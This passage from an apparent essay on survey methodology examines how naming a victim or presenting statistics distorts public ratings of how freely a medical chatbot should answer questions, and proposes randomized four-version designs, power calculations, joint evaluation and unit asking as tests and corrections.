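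All these ratings were of concrete prompts and replies, so judging cases does not protect against non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their argument to the written principles that some companies use in training, but they did not test any. They acknowledge that comparing two specific replies can be more direct than answering an abstract question. It is unknown whether a person's view of Daniel's case would be more stable than their view of an acceptable error rate.

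### Looking for a neutral baseline

To say that people underweight harm when it is presented as statistics, one needs a standard for how much it should weigh. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues propose that in most circumstances "a life is a life", so saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100. Many of their students ranked treatments this way when they saw the totals together. For anyone who accepts this standard on reflection, giving more weight to lives saved in a smaller camp is a distortion. The 44% who preferred to save lives in the smaller camp, even after most of them had agreed that the numbers were equal, may not accept the standard.

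Even if all of a company's respondents agreed that every life counts equally, the company would not know which of their answers to trust. Suppose, with invented figures, that people would tolerate 1,000 needless refusals by a chatbot to prevent Daniel's death and 10,000 to prevent a hundred deaths. That is 1,000 refusals per death in Daniel's case but only 100 per death in the statistic. If every life counts equally, at least one answer has to change. The company could raise the second answer to 100,000 or lower the first to 100. Either change would treat all lives alike, so the principle can't settle whether the case exaggerates the harm or the statistic understates it.

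Slovic mainly faults statistics. Writing about genocide, he argues that they "fail to convey the true meaning of such atrocities". But he also thinks moral feelings, including those about individuals, are too unreliable to follow, so he looks to moral argument and international law instead.

Both individual cases and statistics can distort the values people express, but the evidence is stronger for statistics. Large replications found that naming and picturing a victim has little or no effect on how much people offer to give. They also found, in at least one of the two designs, that people value saving the same number of lives much less when those lives are a small percentage of the total in need. Nobody has compared the two effects in a single survey about AI. On present evidence, a company that replaces Daniel's case with an error rate risks removing a small bias towards caution and introducing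 a larger one towards indifference.

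## How to test for the distortion and correct it

A company can find out which way its questions push people by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the same question and comparing their answers.

### Four versions of one question

A medical chatbot can cause harm by answering wrongly, as it did with Daniel, or by refusing to answer, as it did with the woman who stayed home with a stroke. For this test, we name her Ruth and suppose that she died too. A survey can present each harm either through a named person or as a rate, which makes four versions. Each respondent reads one version and rates from 0 to 100 how freely the chatbot should answer medical questions.

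The facts have to match across the versions. If readers learn only that Daniel died, they must guess how often such deaths happen, and they may guess too high. Every version should therefore give the same two rates, and a named version should add only the person. The versions without Daniel should still explain that the chatbot mistook a heart attack for indigestion, since otherwise his story would also add medical information. Daniel and Ruth should be about the same age and have equally familiar names, because a victim's age or apparent nationality may also affect how people respond.

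Suppose the average ratings are as follows. All the figures are invented.

| | Harm from refusing: rate only | Harm from refusing: Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from answering: rate only | 60 | 68 |
| Harm from answering: Daniel | 50 | 58 |

Naming Daniel lowers the rating by 10 points and naming Ruth raises it by 8, whether or not the other is named. When both are named, the effects nearly cancel, and the rating is only 2 points lower than with rates alone. The rating therefore shifts mainly when only one of them is named. If one company named only Daniel and another named only Ruth, the same public would give them ratings 18 points apart on the same facts.

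A researcher who only compared average ratings with and without a story could miss this effect. If half the readers read about Daniel alone and half about Ruth alone, their average rating would be 59, almost the same as the 60 without any story.

The 60 isn't the correct answer either, because people may underweight both harms when they read about them as rates. The close match between 60 and 58 shows only that the names no longer bias the comparison.

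The company should also ask respondents how often they think each harm occurs. If people who read about Daniel give a higher figure than the rate they were shown, his story has changed their beliefs, and repeating the rate may be enough to correct their answers. Questions about feelings should come after the rating. In an experiment in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, people who described their feelings before deciding on a donation offered about $60, while people who decided first offered about $46. Asking people at the start of a survey how worried they are about medical chatbots might change their answers in a similar way.

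### How many people and how many stories

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real, which they call 80% *power*, while treating a result as significant at the 5% level. To compare two groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 10-point effect of naming Daniel is a d of 0.40, and the company needs about 100 people per group. If the effect is a quarter of that size, 2.5 points or d = 0.10, the company needs sixteen times as many people, about 1,570 per group.

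The larger sample is safer because a d of 0.10 is close to the average effect Lee and Feeley found for gifts of money and time. With 100 people per group, the margin of error around d would be about 0.28 in each direction, so a null result would not rule out an effect that could change a close decision.

Four groups of 1,570 come to 6,280 people. Half as many are enough if the company only wants the average effect of naming Daniel, because it can combine the versions that name Ruth with those that don't. It needs twice the 6,280, or 3,140 people per version, to detect a change of 0.10 in the effect of naming Daniel when Ruth is also named.

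Adding respondents cannot make up for using only one story. Daniel might remind people of their fathers, or his decision to ask a chatbot about chest pain might annoy them. Either reaction would look like an effect of naming a victim.

Results vary a good deal between scenarios. *Influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* describes three experiments that included decisions about allocating vaccines. In two of them, identifying a single person had no effect or made people less willing to help. Identifying a group had a more consistently positive effect, contrary to the usual claim that identifying a single person has the most influence. When identification made people less willing to help, the reason seemed to be emotional reactance, or resistance to feeling pushed.

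A small change of wording may work with one subject but not another. In *Framing Effects in Persuasive Messaging*, Garinther (2021) found that students felt more sympathy for "15 individuals who work for a small accounting company" than for a company "comprised of 15 people". A similar change in descriptions of refugees made readers see them as more able to feel, but did not increase donations or motivation to help.

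Suppose that naming a victim shifts answers by 0.10 on average, but that the shift varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.10. Naming the victim would then shift answers in the opposite direction in about one story in six. A company that tested one story on a million people would measure the shift for that story precisely, but would still know very little about the effect of naming victims in general.

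A better design would use 16 stories, each in a named and an unnamed form, and show each form to about 100 people. The stories could cover drug doses, rashes and fevers as well as chest pain. The analysis must then treat the stories as a sample, as well as the people, which in this example reduces the power from 80% to a little over 60%. Using 32 stories and about 2,080 people per group would restore the power to 80%.

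### Seeing the options side by side

Researchers have studied joint evaluation more than any other correction. It helps most with features that people think should count but find hard to judge in isolation, and the number of victims is the clearest example. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) describes a study in which people who saw only one number offered no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100. When people saw both numbers, they offered almost twice as much for the 200.

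In one experiment, Kogut and Ritov found that the preference for one sick child over a group of seven reversed when people had to choose between them. Of those who had to choose, 45% gave something to the group and 23% to the single child. When people could divide their money, 20 of the 37 who gave anything gave the same amount to each.

Kogut and Ritov removed the single child from the group photograph before showing it beside the child's own photograph. If the child had been in both, anyone who preferred the single child would have seemed to place no value on the others, and people might have chosen the group just to avoid looking unreasonable. A survey that compares Daniel with a hundred deaths should likewise make clear whether his death is one of the hundred.

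Comparing the appeals may also have made people less generous, depending on the baseline. People who saw both appeals gave an average of 5.5 shekels in total if they could divide the money and 7.6 if they had to choose one appeal. People who saw only the single child gave 9.5, but the average across everyone who saw only one appeal, whether for the single child or the group, was 7.6. Against that broader baseline, having to choose made gifts more consistent with the number of children without reducing the total, while people who could divide the money gave less overall.

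*Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving* (Garinther, Arrow and Razavi, 2021) reports three online experiments in which 1,348 people saw several appeals for groups of between one and twelve. They gave more to larger groups, whether the appeals appeared in order of size or at random, and whether or not people saw an overview first. Meier used crowdfunding data to show that the reversal also occurs outside the laboratory. These findings are good evidence that comparing appeals leads people to give more to larger groups. They don't show that people count every victim equally, since someone who gives $5 for one person and $6 for twelve also gives more to the larger group.

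These studies varied the number of victims. Erlandsson also varied whether the patients were identified, in one study of children with cancer and another of adults with Covid-19. People rated how good a treatment project seemed, how worthy of funding it was and how much they approved of it. The table gives the average of these ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two rows give the share who chose the project for identified patients when they had to pick one.

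| Task | Three identified or three unidentified patients | One identified or three unidentified patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rated separately, cancer | 87 and 80 | 80 and 80 |
| Rated separately, Covid-19 | 70 and 60 | 56 and 60 |
| Rated side by side, cancer | 89 and 84 | 63 and 87 |
| Rated side by side, Covid-19 | 77 and 72 | 49 and 77 |
| Chose identified, cancer | 73% | 13% |
| Chose identified, Covid-19 | 65% | 13% |

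When the numbers differed, people who saw one project at a time rated treating one identified patient about as highly as treating three unidentified ones, but people who saw both projects strongly preferred to treat three. When the numbers were equal, comparison reduced the preference for identified patients from 8 and 10 points to about 5 but did not eliminate it. Most people still chose the identified patients, although the instructions suggested a random number generator for anyone with no preference.

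Joint evaluation therefore corrects neglect of numbers better than it corrects favouritism towards identified victims. Respondents who see Daniel's case beside an equally large harm with no named victim may still choose between them based on the name.

The separate ratings also give some reason to doubt that null results for donations carry over to surveys. People who read about three identified patients rated the project more highly, but did not set aside significantly more of an imaginary budget for it. An approval rating resembles the answers a company collects more than a donation does, and it may be easier to influence.

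Comparison also reduces the distortion from percentages. Erlandsson asked people about two projects, one that would treat four out of four patients and one that would treat six out of 100. The project treating four scored 29 points higher when people rated one project alone and 16 points higher when they rated both. When people had to choose, 54% preferred the project treating six. A company that uses rates because it distrusts stories could reduce numbing by showing two rates together, with the number of people harmed under each.

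### Starting with one person

*Unit asking*, which Hsee and colleagues introduced in 2013 to raise donations, builds a comparison into a single question. Donors first say what they would give to help one person, and then what they will give to help the whole group.

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* asked people to imagine an email from a kindergarten principal who wanted to buy Christmas presents for 20 poor children. People who answered only about the 20 offered an average of $47. Those who first considered one child, a method called unit asking, offered $90 for the 20 (a d of about 0.25). In an appeal for 20 children with cancer, unit asking raised offers from $42 to $79. Adding a picture of a child didn't significantly change the effect, so unit asking doesn't seem to depend on showing a face.

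In a further experiment with groups of 20 and 200 children, unit asking made people more sensitive to the number in need. The method therefore changes both the level of concern and its consistency. Its effect is also one of the more dependable findings in research on giving. Lake reports that it held up in the review by Bekkers and colleagues, while the identifiable victim effect did not.

A method that nearly doubles donations is useful to a charity, but a company that wants to know what people value should be more careful with it. Suppose respondents say they would accept 800 needless refusals to prevent one death, then multiply by 100 to get 80,000 for a hundred deaths. If Daniel's photograph raises the first answer to 1,000, the second rises to 100,000. The two answers are still consistent with each other, even though the multiplication has increased the error from 200 to 20,000.

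The first question should therefore describe one person without a name or a photograph. The survey should also ask this question for each of the two harms. If people consider one death from a wrong answer but never one death from a refusal, unit asking could bias the trade-off just as a one-sided story does. No experiment appears to have tried unit asking on rules for AI, so we don't know whether it would raise people's demands as much as it raises donations.

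### A named case on each side

Giving each harm a named victim addresses the distortion directly. People need not become less concerned about Daniel, because Ruth's story can also increase their concern about refusals. In the invented ratings, people's ratings with both names were 2 points from what they would have been with no names.

Erlandsson's equal-numbers comparison is the closest evidence that naming patients on only one side of a choice affects the result. Both projects would treat the same number of patients, but the one with identified patients received 73% or 65% of the choices. Erlandsson didn't include a comparison in which both groups were identified, so the study doesn't show that naming both would have restored an even split.

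The correction depends on the stories being equally strong, and a company can't tell whether they are just by reading them. It can use the four versions to measure each story's effect compared with showing the rates alone, then pair stories whose effects are about the same size. Even a well-matched pair mainly changes how concerned people are about each harm. People still need the rates, preferably side by side, to weigh the harms consistently.

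An editor can easily see that a short survey names only Daniel, but a company with thousands of case descriptions might want a language model to check them. *BAIT*, a 2026 benchmark of passages likely to bias news readers, gives some idea of how well this would work. Two trained annotators marked 50 English news articles, and a third person settled their disagreements. In the final labels, 20 passages across seven articles rely on an identifiable victim.

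The two annotators agreed fairly well about which articles contained such a passage, with a kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Six models then tried the same task after seeing ten worked examples. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms, averaged about 0.4 for deciding whether an article relied on an identifiable victim. A model would score 0.4 if it found three of the seven articles that did and wrongly flagged five others. For finding the passage itself, the average was only 0.09.

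These scores are imprecise because they come from only seven articles, and the models received a one-line definition while the annotators had a detailed guide. Newer models may also do better. But a tool with these scores could at most suggest texts for a person to check, and a text it did not flag could still have the problem.

Another problem is that the benchmark's definition excludes stories told alongside statistics. Every version in the four-version design includes both rates, so a model that applied the definition perfectly would not flag the version that names only Daniel, even though that version changed the ratings most. A company would need to give the model a different instruction, such as to list every harm in the text and say which ones have a named victim.

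### Reflection and discussion

Asking people to think harder is one possible correction, but in the few available tests it has mainly reduced concern. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes an earlier study by Moche and colleagues in which deliberation exercises made people more sensitive to the number of victims by reducing gifts to the single identified victim, without increasing gifts to the many. Teaching people about the effect had a similar result in the first Rokia experiment. This kind of reflection improves consistency, but the results don't show whether the lower level of concern is closer to what people value.

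Nor can a company assume that every form of reasoning narrows the gap, since step-by-step reasoning widened it in Raiyan's experiments with language models.

Group discussion might work differently, because one member could mention the people a story leaves out. But if everyone on a panel has read about Daniel, they could also strengthen one another's first reaction. No experiment seems to have tested whether group deliberation reduces an identified victim's effect on the rule people state.

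A company could run such a test by giving each panel one of the four versions, collecting private ratings before and after the discussion, and checking whether the differences between versions shrink. If the ratings for two versions moved from 50 and 68 to 58 and 60, discussion would have removed most of the distortion, whereas a move to 40 and 75 would mean that discussion had increased it.

The test would be expensive because people on the same panel influence one another, so ten members provide less information than ten separate respondents. If ratings within a panel of ten correlate at 0.1, the company needs 1.9 times as many people as it would with separate respondents. Detecting a distortion of d = 0.10 would take about 300 panels per version, while d = 0.40 would take about 19. The company could therefore find out whether discussion leaves a large distortion in place, but probably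 not a small one.

### Which answer people endorse

Joint evaluation is itself a frame, because it draws attention to whatever differs between the options, and people may give that difference more weight than they would in any other setting. Comparison made Erlandsson's participants respond much more strongly to when patients were treated. When they rated one project at a time, they gave almost the same score to treating six patients now (73) as to treating six a year later (70). When they rated the two side by side, the scores were 81 and 58. When they had to choose, 80% preferred treating four patients now to treating six in a year.

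*The Closing-the-Gap Effect* gives an example from fundraising. People decided how much money from a £100 lottery should go to charities that were close to their fundraising goal or far from it. When people considered each kind of charity separately, they gave similar amounts, about £51 and £56. When they saw both, they gave £35 to the charity close to its goal and £65 to the other. They seem to have treated distance from the goal as a sign of need, but only when they could compare the two charities.

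The company has to choose between rules, so comparing rules resembles its real decision more closely than judging a single case does. This is a good reason to use joint evaluation for rules, but a weaker reason to compare Daniel with Ruth, because no rule will let the company choose which of two particular people to save.

It is better to let respondents judge between their own answers. Someone could rate how freely the chatbot should answer after reading about Daniel, and again after reading only the rates. The survey would then show both ratings and explain that the facts were the same. The respondent could keep either rating, choose a new one, or explain why both are right. This method follows from the definition of distortion and doesn't require the company to decide in advance which answer is correct.

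People may still endorse whichever answer is easiest to defend. The review *Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* (2023) describes experiments in which people filled in a number to make two medical projects equally worthwhile. Over 90% gave numbers that valued men and women equally. When the same people later had to choose between the projects they had matched, over 80% chose the one for women. The review suggests that people prefer to express valuations they can easily justify, and that a forced choice brings out preferences they would not otherwise express.

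The endorsed answer still has value, since someone can believe that men and women matter equally and yet lean one way in a tie. But a respondent who says Daniel's name should make no difference may be telling the company what a fair person is supposed to say. Private answers would reduce this pressure, and a follow-up a week later would show whether the endorsement lasts.

Random assignment provides a stricter check. Suppose half the respondents start with the version that names only Daniel and half with the version that names only Ruth, and everyone then reads the other version before giving a final rating. The two halves have the same values on average, so their final ratings should be about the same. If their average ratings start at 50 and 68 and finish at 59 and 60, respondents have largely corrected the distortion themselves. If the averages finish at 52 and 66, most of the gap still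 depends on which story respondents read first, and hardly anyone would consider that a reason to rate the case differently.

Some respondents will keep two different ratings and explain why. One might say they learned from Daniel's story, but not from the rate, how hard it is for a frightened man to judge a confident reply. The company can test that explanation by giving other respondents the same information without mentioning Daniel. If their ratings fall by just as much, the information accounts for the change, and the company has no reason to correct it.
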